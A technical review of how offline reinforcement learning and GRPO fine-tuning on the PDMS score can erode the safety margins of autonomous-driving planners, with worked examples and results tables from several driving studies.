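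An advantage of 1 point may be large or small in practice. Behind a lead car at a steady 20 m/s, cutting the headway from 2.0 s to 1.2 s gains 16 m once. After that, the car travels at the same speed as it would at the longer headway, so a reward for distance covered gives the closer follower a single small gain, which would have little effect at a high β. The gain is larger if closing up also lets the car get through a traffic light or stops others from merging in front.

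The weighting can't produce a headway below 1.2 s in this example, however low β is. It can make the whole policy drive like the boldest fifth of the logged drivers, but no more boldly than that in the situations the log covers.

### Two forms of pessimism

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the critic's training. In the form that Guillen-Perez uses, the critic minimises

α × ( E[ln Σ exp Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a_log)] ) + Bellman error,

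where the sum covers all possible actions and a_log is the action in the record. The logarithm acts as a soft maximum, so reducing it lowers the highest estimates most. Subtracting Q(s, a_log) raises the estimates for logged actions. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty's downward push on each action's value estimate is α times the difference between the action's share of Σ exp Q and its share of the log. Suppose the critic's value estimates for headways of 0.5, 1.2 and 2.0 s are 3, 2 and 1 points, and these headways make up 0%, 20% and 80% of the log. Their shares of the sum are 67%, 24% and 9%. The penalty therefore strongly lowers the estimate for 0.5 s, which never appears in the log, slightly lowers the one for 1.2 s and raises the one for 2.0 s.

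CQL favours recorded actions over unrecorded ones, and common actions over rare ones. If the Bellman targets stay fixed at 1 for the 1.2 s headway and 0 for the 2.0 s headway, CQL gives the 2.0 s headway the higher value once α exceeds about 1.07. This assumes a squared Bellman error and a separate estimate for each action. Guillen-Perez set α to 10, and Xu and colleagues set it to 0.01. Their rewards have different scales, so 1.07 isn't a threshold for their systems, but α can determine whether a CQL policy drives like the fastest logged drivers or like the majority.

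Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) avoids asking about unrecorded actions during training. It learns a second function, V(s), the value of being in a state. With u = Q(s, a_log) − V(s), Xu and colleagues write its two losses as

L_V = E[ |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u² ] and L_Q = E[ (Q(s, a_log) − r − γV(s′))² ],

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise, and the second loss drops the V(s′) term when the episode has ended. If τ is 0.5, V is the average value of the logged actions. A higher τ gives more weight to actions that did better than V, so V moves up towards the best logged action. In the headway example, with values of 1 and 0, the average is 0.2. At τ = 0.7, the setting that Xu and colleagues chose, V is 0.37, and as τ approaches 1, so does V.

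IQL usually then extracts a policy with the exp(A/β) weights. Changing V shifts both advantages equally, so the 1.2 s headway still gets 65%. Xu and colleagues instead choose the highest-valued of 16 actions, some of which may be missing from the data for that state. They add the CQL penalty to their losses, which helps hold down the value estimates for those actions.

CQL and IQL both address overestimation. They also keep a policy near recorded driving, which makes a half-second headway unlikely if nobody in the log drove that way. Neither can supply a crash penalty that the data don't contain. IQL also isn't biased toward the more cautious of two recorded actions, and CQL is biased toward it only if that action is common and α is high. Protecting the margin within the recorded range requires reward labels that penalise short headways, or a separate constraint on headway.

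### Evidence from trained policies

In several experiments, offline RL made behaviour safer, in some cases with a poor reward. None of the five studies below reports headway, TTC or clearance for the policies it trained, so they provide only indirect evidence about margins.

In the broadest of them, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents on simulated robot tasks with five offline methods, including CQL and IQL. In their main tests, they replaced the correct reward with zeros, random numbers or its negative. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward without falling. On some of its datasets, policies trained on wrong rewards matched or beat those trained on the correct one, and kept the robot upright longer than policies trained by imitation.

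The explanation combines pessimism with a helpful bias in the data. The recordings stopped when the robot fell, so the long recordings showed good hopping. A pessimistic method gives low value to leaving the recorded situations, and the robot had to stay upright to remain within them. Li and colleagues prove more generally that a sufficiently pessimistic method finds a policy that stays within the data and comes close to the highest reward any such policy could get, whatever reward is used. If all the policies that stay within the data are good, a wrong reward can do little harm.

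The protection disappeared when the data lacked this bias. For a running robot whose recordings all lasted 1,000 steps, policies trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. When the recordings came from a varied mix of policies, wrong rewards generally gave worse results than the correct reward. CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on every dataset for a two-legged walker, while IQL was more robust.

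Human driving logs plausibly meet the condition for crashes, since nearly all of the driving in them is crash-free, but they don't meet it for safety margins. A recording doesn't stop when the driver tailgates, and a policy can stay within the data at a following gap of either 1.2 s or 2.0 s, so the reward determines which gap the policy learns.

Filtering the training data may help. On a robot-safety benchmark, Li and colleagues removed every transition that broke a safety rule and then trained agents with two ordinary offline methods. Most of the agents performed about as well as the best specialised safety methods, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle. A developer could similarly remove all driving below a chosen headway. But if another car cut in and left a shorter gap, the policy would be in a situation the filtered data no longer covered.

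Guillen-Perez provides the most direct evidence from driving. An imitation policy and a CQL policy, trained on the same data with the same network design, drove through 1,000 unseen Waymo scenes in closed-loop simulation. The imitation policy collided in 31.1% of them and the CQL policy in 4.1%. The abstract gives the reduction as 7.4-fold, although the ratio of the two rates is 7.6. The success rate was 17.3% for the imitation policy and 54.4% for the CQL policy.

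This is good evidence that value learning can reduce crashes, but it is a weak test of a reward that favours progress. The reward already penalised a TTC below 2.5 s, and the imitation policy drove poorly and sometimes went round in circles. About 41% of the CQL policy's runs also ended without the car succeeding, colliding or leaving the road. If the car was slow or stationary in many of them, caution may explain part of the fall in collisions.

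The reward in Xu and colleagues' experiment is closer to the kind that should erode safety margins. It gave one point per metre and deducted 10 for each collision during the agent's own movements, so ten metres of progress roughly offset one collision. Even so, in 32 test runs, the best offline RL policy had 2.0 collisions per 100 m, against 6.7 for imitation, and it covered more ground per decision. Its training data came from a planner designed to avoid collisions and from an earlier policy's own runs, including failures. An offline RL policy trained on the planner's data alone had 3.7 collisions per 100 m, but it hit vehicles seven times, against about four for imitation. Those vehicle counts are too small to establish a difference, and a sidewalk agent with a three-second reaction delay is a poor model of a car.

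Lee and colleagues found little difference between imitation and offline value learning on human highway data. Imitation earned an average total reward of 1,202, CQL 1,261 and IQL 1,262, each with an uncertainty range of more than 130 points. The total combines speed, spacing and accidents, so a policy could raise it by driving faster while keeping less distance.

The results most suggestive of a hidden loss of safety come from Noguchi and Yamamoto's tests of different training data. They kept the reward and method the same and changed only which policies generated the data. They added different amounts of random noise to the base planner, VAD, which was trained by imitation. The table gives their simulator results, all with the imitation term at the same strength.

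| Source of the training data | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Collisions, safety-critical scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD with medium and strong noise | 46.5% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| The same two, plus one part in twelve random driving | 46.7% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| VAD with strong noise only | 70.9% | 38.7% | 69.4% |
| VAD with medium noise and random driving, half each | 72.0% | 35.8% | 74.7% |
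| Random driving only | 67.0% | 45.3% | 74.2% |

Their main version used the data in the first row with a weaker imitation term.

A developer who tested only in ordinary traffic would choose the half-random dataset. Of the 21 datasets Noguchi and Yamamoto compared, the policy trained on it completed the most of the route and had the fewest collisions in ordinary traffic, but it crashed in three-quarters of the safety-critical scenes. Training on the dataset with one-twelfth random driving hardly changed the results in ordinary traffic but doubled the collisions in safety-critical scenes.

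Margin erosion could produce this pattern, but so could other faults. In the example scenes, the policy trained on the half-random data tended to swerve around obstacles instead of stopping. It once swerved into the oncoming lane, and it hit a bus that blocked the whole road. The reward had no progress term, so these results don't show what such a term does. Noguchi and Yamamoto suspect that random driving includes so many absurd actions, such as swerving on a straight road, that the critic learns to rate going straight highly by comparison. Data from a more consistent planner repeatedly link its usual actions with collisions, which would lower the value the critic gives those actions and make stopping more attractive.

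## How fine-tuning on recorded scenes favours the faster plan

Log-based fine-tuning gives every proposed plan a simulator score, so it avoids the errors of a learned critic. GRPO then uses the difference between each plan's score and the scores of other plans for the same scene. When all of those plans are safe, the difference is usually due to progress.

### One scene, step by step

For each recorded scene, Ye and colleagues carry out four steps:

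1. The policy proposes a group of eight plans by sampling from its own probabilities. Each plan consists of eight positions over four seconds.
2. The simulator drives each plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and computes a reward Rᵢ for plan i.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (σ + ε). Here R̄ is the group's mean reward, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
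4. Training raises the probability of plans with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of plans with a negative one.

To limit the last step, let ρᵢ be a plan's new probability divided by its probability when the policy proposed it. Training maximises the group average of

min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 0.8, 1.2) × Aᵢ),

minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The clip function replaces any ρᵢ outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of that range. Once a good plan has become 20% more likely, making it more likely still gains nothing until the policy proposes a new group.

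Suppose a group has four plans with EP values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and all four pass every other check in PDMS. The table shows their scores and advantages, first in this case and then if the fastest plan causes a collision that reduces its score to zero.

| EP of the plan | PDMS, all safe | Advantage, all safe | PDMS, fastest crashes | Advantage, fastest crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.875 | −1.34 | 0.875 | 0.47 |
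| 0.8 | 0.917 | −0.45 | 0.917 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.45 | 0.958 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.34 | 0 | −1.73 |

If the plans are nearly identical, with EP of 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, the differences in score are ten times smaller than in the all-safe group. The standard deviation is also ten times smaller, so the advantages are almost the same. If full progress is 80 m, training favours a plan that gets 80 cm further than the next one about as strongly as a plan that gets 8 m further.

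The same thing happens in the earlier car-following example. If the group contains only those two plans, holding speed gets an advantage of +1 and slowing down gets −1, even though holding speed leaves the smaller gap. These values would hardly change if the slower plan covered 79 m instead of 65 m.

A developer can add other rewards that also differ between plans in a group. For one of their planners, Ye and colleagues keep separate reward terms for output format and scene perception. But among plans that pass every check, the only difference PDMS itself rewards is greater progress.

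Dividing by σ also makes a crash count for less relative to progress. By average PDMS, the fastest plan in the table beats the next-fastest one as long as it crashes in fewer than 4.2% of scenes. After the division, the fastest plan's advantage is 0.89 higher than the next-fastest plan's in every safe scene and 2.41 lower in every scene where it crashes. The update therefore favours the fastest plan as long as it crashes in fewer than 27% of scenes.

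This calculation assumes that the policy proposes the four plans equally often and can't distinguish the dangerous scenes from the safe ones. A policy that can distinguish them may learn to drive fast only in the safe ones, so 27% isn't a prediction of the crash rate. The calculation does show that GRPO can give small gains in progress far more influence than PDMS does.

### Training on PDMS can lower PDMS

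Ye and colleagues compared two rewards on AutoDrive-P3, a planner built on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and generates text. AutoDrive-P3's text output includes its planned trajectory. Both training runs started from the same imitation-trained version and differed only in the planning reward. One run used PDMS, and the other used the collision and drivable-area terms plus a reward for ending near where the human driver ended.

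With PDMS as the reward, EP rose from 81.7 to 88.8 in three passes through the training scenes. But collisions and road departures became more frequent, and the average PDMS itself fell from 87.8 to 85.7.

The table compares this run with the alternatives that Ye and colleagues tested. All figures are simulator scores out of 100 on NAVSIM's standard test scenes. None measures the physical gap the car leaves.

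| Planner and training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | TTC check | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDrive-P3, PDMS only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 88.8 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| AutoDrive-P3, safety and endpoint only | 99.1 | 97.7 | 81.5 | 97.3 | 89.7 |
| AutoDrive-P3, earlier schedule | 98.9 | 97.7 | 83.7 | 96.6 | 90.2 |
| AutoDrive-P3, Run-then-Walk | 98.6 | 97.3 | 88.9 | 95.5 | 91.8 |
| ReCogDrive, earlier training | 98.1 | 97.7 | 86.5 | 94.9 | 90.6 |
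| ReCogDrive, Run-then-Walk | 98.6 | 97.9 | 85.9 | 95.8 | 91.0 |

The TTC figure for the first run is the closest this experiment comes to evidence of margin erosion. In about 15% of the scenes, the plan either caused a collision or came within 0.9 s of one. The formula should have discouraged those plans, since failing the TTC check lowers the score by as much as full progress raises it.

Ye and colleagues attribute the result to some parts of the score being easier to learn than others. An imitation-trained planner that stops short can raise EP simply by driving further, so the policy learned to drive aggressively first and began to correct its safety failures only after progress had levelled off. By then, they say, training was selecting the safest plans from among aggressive ones.

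The way GRPO normalises rewards may also contribute. Nearly every scene with only safe plans pushes the policy at full strength towards the faster ones, however little the extra distance adds to PDMS. Scenes with a crash push the other way, but they count for much less relative to the safe scenes than they do in the average score. The experiments don't test this explanation, since every run normalised the rewards in the same way.

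A fall in PDMS isn't inevitable, either. ReCogDrive, a planner that combines a vision-language model with a separate trajectory generator, also trains on PDMS. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the score of its smaller version from 86.3 to 90.5.

### Progress first, safety second

Ye and colleagues call their remedy Run-then-Walk. The "Run" stage trains on PDMS until progress levels off. The "Walk" stage then replaces PDMS with

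gate × (NC + DAC + E),

where the gate is 0 if the plan scores zero on collisions or drivable area, and 1 otherwise. E is a reward for ending near the human driver's final position. It depends on the forward distance between the two endpoints plus the sideways distance.

The endpoint reward, E, is very loose. Ye and colleagues chose a step size of 10. If the unit is metres, a plan earns the maximum reward of 1 when it ends less than 20 m from the human's endpoint. The reward drops to 0.8 at 20 m and by another 0.2 for every further 10 m, reaching zero at 60 m.

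Suppose that full progress is 80 m and the human driver covered 70 m. The four safe plans in the example end between 2 and 14 m from the human's endpoint, so each earns the full reward of 3, and this part of training no longer favours the faster plan. If the fastest plan crashes, it earns 0 and gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as under PDMS. The new reward therefore discourages crashing about as strongly as before, and removes the opposing incentive to gain a little distance in every safe scene.

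This fits the results. In the second stage, AutoDrive-P3's progress score barely changed, at 88.9, while its collision score rose from 94.8 to 98.6 and its drivable-area score from 95.1 to 97.3. The TTC score rose from 84.8 to 95.5 even though the new reward has no TTC term, presumably because plans that avoid collisions also tend to avoid near-collisions.

The second stage also has a new reference policy. The first stage penalizes the policy for moving away from its imitation-trained starting point. The second penalizes it for moving away from the faster policy that the first stage produced, so safety training doesn't simply bring back the old, slower driving.

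The repair can work only if the fast policy still proposes some safe plans. If a policy proposes a fast and safe plan with probability p, a group of G plans contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that is 34% when p is 5% and 8% when p is 1%. When every plan in a group fails the gate, they all earn zero, so the planning reward cannot rank them. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend switching stages before fast and safe plans become too rare, but they give no general rule for when to switch.

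Ye and colleagues also tried adding the TTC check to the second-stage reward. The TTC score rose from 95.5 to 96.0, and the collision and drivable-area scores each rose by 0.1. Progress fell from 88.9 to 86.9, which brought PDMS down from 91.8 to 91.2. They described the TTC reward as over-conservative and left it out. That choice follows from comparing recipes by PDMS, and a developer who put more weight on near-collisions could reasonably have kept the reward.

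Whether Run-then-Walk made driving safer depends on the training it replaced. AutoDrive-P3's previous schedule began with strict safety constraints and gradually relaxed them. Compared with that schedule, Run-then-Walk raised PDMS from 90.2 to 91.8 and cut the number of passes through the data from ten to five, but the collision, drivable-area and TTC scores all fell slightly. The share of scenes that failed the TTC check rose by about a third, from 3.4% to 4.5%.

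By contrast, ReCogDrive, whose previous training used PDMS throughout, improved on all three safety scores, while its progress score fell from 86.5 to 85.9. It had five passes with the PDMS reward and one with the second-stage reward.

AutoDrive-P3's results on other tests were mixed. In the original scenes of navhard, a harder NAVSIM test, its TTC score rose from 95.1 to 95.8, while its drivable-area score fell from 88.7 to 86.9. In navhard's synthetic scenes, its TTC score fell from 77.8 to 76.3, while its drivable-area score rose from 68.3 to 72.1. On nuScenes, the average collision rate of its plans fell from 0.08% to 0.06%. Ye and colleagues report these results without error ranges, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

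One of their illustrations closely resembles the car-following example. The imitation-trained planner follows a truck and earns an EP of 0.79 and a PDMS of 0.913, which matches the formula for a plan that passes every check: (5 × 0.79 + 7) / 12 is about 0.91. After Run-then-Walk, EP and PDMS are both 1.00. Ye and colleagues describe the first plan as braking too much and the second as keeping a safe gap. They may be right, but the scores can't confirm it, because the first plan already had full marks for safety and the entire gain in PDMS came from covering more distance while following the truck. They also don't give either gap in metres.

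### Changes that the score leaves out

Zhu and colleagues looked for changes in driving that PDMS can't reveal. They ran other teams' released planners, in versions from before and after optimisation, on NAVSIM's standard test of 12,146 scenes and compared the change in score with separate measurements of the driving. They could compare many planners because they didn't retrain any, but the two versions of a planner sometimes differ in more than the training reward.

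PDMS can miss a change in behaviour in three ways. The formula may omit the behaviour, the behaviour may vary without crossing a threshold, or the simulator may smooth out the change before the scorer measures it.

The score omits driving direction. The 42 pairs of trajectories described earlier had almost identical scores, although one in each pair went against traffic. When Zhu and colleagues gave direction the same weight as progress, the wrong-way trajectories scored 0.278 lower on average. When they made direction a gate instead, those trajectories scored 0.797 lower.

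Comfort shows the effect of thresholds. PDMS combines six comfort checks into one pass-or-fail result. The check on sideways acceleration can never fail, because the simulated car's value is always zero. Zhu and colleagues also examined DiffusionDrive, a planner whose second version chooses among 800 candidate plans per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, candidates tied for the highest PDMS, with about 147 plans in each tie on average. The tied plans ranged from gentle to violent, with peak sideways accelerations from about 1 to 6.3 m/s². Because their scores are equal, a reward based on PDMS does not favour the gentle plans.

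Smoothing happens because the simulated car doesn't follow a plan exactly. A controller steers it along the planned path within the limits of a simple model of a car's motion, and PDMS measures the resulting motion. Reinforcement learning raised the average peak acceleration in the smaller ReCogDrive's plans from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but in the simulated motion it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

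Zhu and colleagues smoothed the positions planned by the newer DiffusionDrive. This removed 70% to 74% of the jitter in the plans' direction but changed average PDMS by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner could therefore produce much rougher plans and still score almost the same.

The next table shows the changes after reinforcement learning. PDMS and driving direction are scores out of 100. Heading jitter adds up the changes in turning from one part of a four-second plan to the next, so a zigzag has much more jitter than a steady curve. The last column gives the largest distance between the planned and simulated positions, averaged over scenes.

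| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Heading jitter (radians) | Distance from plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.58 → 0.89 m |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.58 → 0.98 m |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.58 → 1.24 m |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.75 m |

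Fine-tuning raised the PDMS of ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive, but both kept to the correct driving direction less often and produced much rougher plans. When Zhu and colleagues rescored DiffusionDrive's plans with EPDMS, which includes driving direction and more comfort terms, its gain shrank from 2.9 points to 0.3, too little to distinguish from no change. Both versions of ReCogDrive still improved, but by less than under PDMS.

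NoRD is a counterexample. It also trained on PDMS, but its plans became 0.16 m/s slower and 0.66 m shorter on average, while its PDMS, driving direction and smoothness all improved. Its progress score still rose by 9.1 points, because a plan that fails a gate earns no credit for progress and the share of plans that passed the gates rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among the passing plans, progress hardly changed.

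Two things may have protected NoRD. Its imitation-trained version scored low, so it could gain a lot just by avoiding crashes and road departures. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving, which rules out many of the odd shapes a freer planner could produce. Zhu and colleagues offer the fixed set as a possible explanation but haven't tested it.

Most of the measurements concern lane direction and smoothness, and none gives the gap to other vehicles. They show that training on PDMS can worsen behaviour that the score doesn't cover, but not that these planners follow other vehicles more closely. The few TTC figures vary from test to test. In NAVSIM's synthetic test scenes, which start the car from positions that the human driver never reached, reinforcement learning raised the progress scores of the two ReCogDrive versions by 6.1 and 5.6 points and lowered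 their TTC scores by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Plan-R1, a planner, in the nuPlan simulator. It too made more progress after reinforcement learning, with no clear change in collisions or TTC failures. Its reward gives TTC five times the weight of progress. Even so, its average peak forward jerk rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ in replayed traffic, with no clear change in the comfort pass rate. In both cases the TTC scores count only failures to meet a threshold, so the planners could have lost some margin above it without lowering their scores. The study also found that some score gains become losses when the planner has to replan repeatedly, depending on how the simulator carries out its plans. In the tests where three planners' PDMS fell after reinforcement learning, their TTC scores also fell, by 6 to 22 points.

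### When the safe plan is much slower

In ordinary scenes, a faster plan is often safe, at least as measured by PDMS. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) examined scenes where the car has to brake hard or move around an obstacle. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real camera images. They placed the object on the path the human driver had taken, at a point the car would reach in half a second to two seconds. The edited and original images differ only in the object and its shadow, so any change in the plan is a response to the object.

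The researchers wanted to know whether GRPO could teach ReCogDrive to react if its training included hazardous scenes. They built 300 of these scenes and had the imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive propose groups of 8, 16 and 32 plans for each one. They scored the plans with PDMS and checked which ones GRPO would reinforce, but did not run the training.

| Result in the 300 scenes | 8 plans | 16 plans | 32 plans |
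|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS differs within the group | 12.7% | 19.7% | 26.3% |
| At least one safe plan scores above the group's average | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

In most scenes, all the plans got the same score, so every advantage was zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the planning reward. For inserted cars, this happened in every group, even with 32 plans per group, probably because every plan drove into the car. GRPO can make a plan more likely only if the policy already proposes it sometimes, which also limits the second stage of Run-then-Walk.

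Where PDMS did distinguish between plans, it usually scored unsafe ones higher. With groups of 32, the scores differed in 79 of the 300 scenes, but a safe plan scored above average in only four of them. In the other 75, every plan that training would have reinforced was unsafe by the stricter rules of Theodoridis and colleagues. Many of these plans would have driven the car straight into the pedestrian.

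The disagreement comes partly from the simulator. PDMS is based on the motion of the simulated car, which may miss the pedestrian even when the planned path doesn't. *ReactBench-AD* uses the planned path itself. It also counts any sideways contact between a moving car and a pedestrian as the car's fault, while NAVSIM's rules do so only in some cases. A plan could therefore score well on PDMS despite grazing the pedestrian from the side. If a real car smoothed the plan in the same way as the simulator, some of the plans that *ReactBench-AD* counts as unsafe might not hit anyone, but the pedestrian's safety would then depend on the controller failing to follow the plan.

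Theodoridis and colleagues also tested finished planners before and after reinforcement learning on PDMS. The table covers cars travelling below 20 km/h and two seconds from the object. The last three columns show how many more plans per 100 were safe when the planner could see the object than when it couldn't. SimWAM is a planner built on a video-generation model.

| Planner version | PDMS | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
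|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, first driving stage | 84.1 | 2.38 | 4.99 | 10.39 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation | 86.5 | 0.85 | 1.36 | 4.88 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 3.29 |
| SimWAM, imitation | 90.3 | 0.45 | 2.10 | 6.13 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement learning | 91.9 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 4.14 |

Both planners scored higher on PDMS after reinforcement learning and reacted less to all three objects, though some of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. ReCogDrive had already lost most of its reactions before reinforcement learning began, so the progress reward can't have caused that loss. It happened between the first driving stage and the later imitation stage, when the planner also received a new trajectory generator. A more general explanation is that each stage trained on ordinary driving, where hard braking is almost never the right plan.

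GRPO couldn't reinforce braking that the policy never proposed, so Theodoridis and colleagues taught braking by imitation. They built 11,742 hazardous scenes and gave each one a target plan that follows the human driver's path but brakes steadily, at no more than 8 m/s², to stop 1 m before the object. To keep the planner from braking for every inserted object, they added an equal number of scenes with the same objects beside the path and an equal number of unedited scenes. They trained only ReCogDrive's trajectory generator, starting from the imitation-trained version, for 276 steps.

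Averaged over all objects and distances, seeing the object made an extra 0.5 plans per 100 safe before this training and an extra 41.4 afterwards. When the planner still hit something, seeing the object reduced the impact speed by 9.9 km/h, compared with 0.3 km/h before training. The planner also reacted to animals, which it hadn't seen in training. A further test used unedited images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed reported to the planner. The share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%, so the planner hadn't merely learned to recognise edited images.

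It didn't become overcautious in ordinary traffic, either. In the original versions of the test scenes, its planned distance fell by at least 20% in only 0.9% of cases. On NAVSIM's standard test, its collision score rose from 98.1 to 98.7 and its TTC score from 94.2 to 94.9, while its progress score fell from 80.6 to 79.3. PDMS fell from 86.2 to 86.0, so a developer choosing between the two versions by PDMS would keep the earlier one, which hardly brakes for a pedestrian.

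## How closed-loop driving enlarges the error

A car on the road follows only the first part of each plan, often about half a second, before the policy plans again. If one plan is slightly too fast, the next one starts with a higher speed and a smaller gap. The policy may then slow down, or it may add the same excess to the new speed.

### The compounding-error bound

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a well-known result about this feedback in 2010. It concerns a policy that imitates an expert over T decisions. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible. Let ε be the average probability that the policy chooses differently from the expert in the situations that the expert reaches. Then

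expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + εT².

The policy departs from the expert at least once in T decisions with probability at most εT. After the first departure, it may be in a situation that its training never covered, so in the worst case it incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining decision, which adds at most T. Multiplying this by the probability of a departure bounds the expected added cost at εT².

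Suppose a policy makes two decisions a second for a minute, so T is 120, and departs from the expert once in 1,000 decisions. Under the bound, the extra cost can be as high as 14.4. If each departure did harm for only one decision, the extra cost would be about 0.12. Doubling the length of the drive would quadruple the 14.4 but only double the 0.12.

The difference between the two figures depends on how well the policy recovers from errors. The bound assumes no recovery, but a car that drifts slightly on a straight road usually returns to its lane. If the policy always recovers within k decisions, the extra cost grows roughly as kεT instead of εT².

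*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested whether planners recover in turns, using 269 turns from three photorealistic simulators. On NAVSIM's turn scenes, the plans of four released planners succeeded in 86% to 95% of cases. In closed loop, the same planners passed only 9% to 68% of the turns, even under a more lenient rule. When one of them, garage, planned from the human driver's recorded positions inside junctions, 2% to 3% of its plans strayed more than a metre from the human path within two seconds. The share was 12% when it planned from junction positions it had reached by itself.

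The researchers then rotated each plan in 71 failed turns by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2°. This rescued 36 of the turns, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued three. A small correction can therefore decide whether a turn succeeds, if it consistently points the right way. These were steering failures, so they are evidence of compounding error but not of shorter following distances.

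The bound is of little use for a policy that a reward has made faster everywhere. It depends on how often the policy departs from the expert, but not on the size or direction of those departures. A policy that always plans 0.2 m/s faster than the human differs from the human in every situation, so ε is 1 and the bound exceeds the highest cost any policy could incur. Estimating the lost margin requires tracking the speed from one plan to the next.

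### The same excess, eight times

Suppose the ego vehicle and the lead car both travel at 20 m/s, 30 m apart, and the policy replans every half second. If one plan is 0.2 m/s too fast and the ego vehicle holds that speed for four seconds, the gap shrinks by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 m.

Now suppose that every plan is 0.2 m/s faster than the car's current speed. The excess is 0.2 m/s in the first half second, 0.4 m/s in the second and 1.6 m/s in the eighth. The car uses

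0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4 + … + 1.6) = 3.6 m.

If each of N replans, h seconds apart, adds b m/s of excess speed, the safety margin shrinks by b × h × N(N + 1) / 2 metres. With b = 0.2 m/s and 16 replans over eight seconds, it shrinks by 13.6 m.

Imitation errors that vary at random cancel on average. If each plan is equally likely to be 0.2 m/s too fast or too slow, independently of the others, the average loss of margin over four seconds is zero, with a standard deviation of 1.4 m, so some drives lose margin and others gain it. A reward that favours the faster of two safe plans in nearly every scene pushes all the plans towards higher speeds, so their errors add up.

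| Speed error in the plans | Excess speed at the end | Gap used in 4 s | Final headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m/s | 0 m | 1.50 s |
| 0.2 m/s once, then held | 0.2 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.45 s |
| 0.2 m/s added at each replan | 1.6 m/s | 3.6 m | 1.22 s |
| The same, but each replan after the first also removes half of the existing excess | 0.4 m/s | 1.4 m | 1.40 s |

In the last row, the policy corrects its speed but keeps adding the same bias, so its excess speed settles near 0.4 m/s. The gap keeps shrinking, but much more slowly than without the correction.

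None of these cases would fail the TTC check in PDMS. Even in the worst one, the TTC after four seconds is 26.4 / 1.6 = 16.5 s, compared with a threshold of 0.9 s.

The example assumes that the policy plans relative to its current speed. A policy that had instead learned to prefer a headway of 1.2 s over 1.5 s would close to 1.2 s and stay there, however often it replanned. It would also lose margin, but a single long plan could reveal the whole loss, whereas a bias in each speed change becomes fully visible only when the policy replans repeatedly as it drives.

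### One planner, two ways of moving the car

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the gains from optimisation persist when a planner replans repeatedly. They used 288 difficult scenes in which another planner had failed. The scenes came from WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. Each planner replanned every half second for four seconds while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The researchers then computed PDMS for the path the car had driven.

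They moved the car in two ways. In one condition, a controller steered and accelerated a simple simulated car along each plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan put it after half a second and gave it the speed the plan implied at that point. Everything else stayed the same, and each planner's first plan was identical in both conditions.

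The table gives PDMS on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after optimisation. Qwen-Drive is a planner built on a vision-language model. TOAD adds a search for higher-scoring plans to a trained planner without retraining it. The other rows compare imitation-trained planners with the same planners after reinforcement learning. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Planner | With a controller | Change | With playback | Change |
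|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

Reinforcement learning helped ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive when a controller tracked their plans, but hurt them when the simulator played the plans back. The reversals are too large to be chance variation between scenes. Under playback, reinforcement learning increased the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 26 to 111. With the controller, the number fell from 66 to 27. NoRD and TOAD improved in both conditions.

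The large difference in Qwen-Drive's reversal appeared when the planner repeatedly planned from the states its earlier plans had produced. The way the car carries out a single plan doesn't explain the reversal. When the researchers froze the first plan and let the car follow it to the end, playback lowered the reinforcement-trained version's score by only 0.005 relative to the controller, a difference that could be chance.

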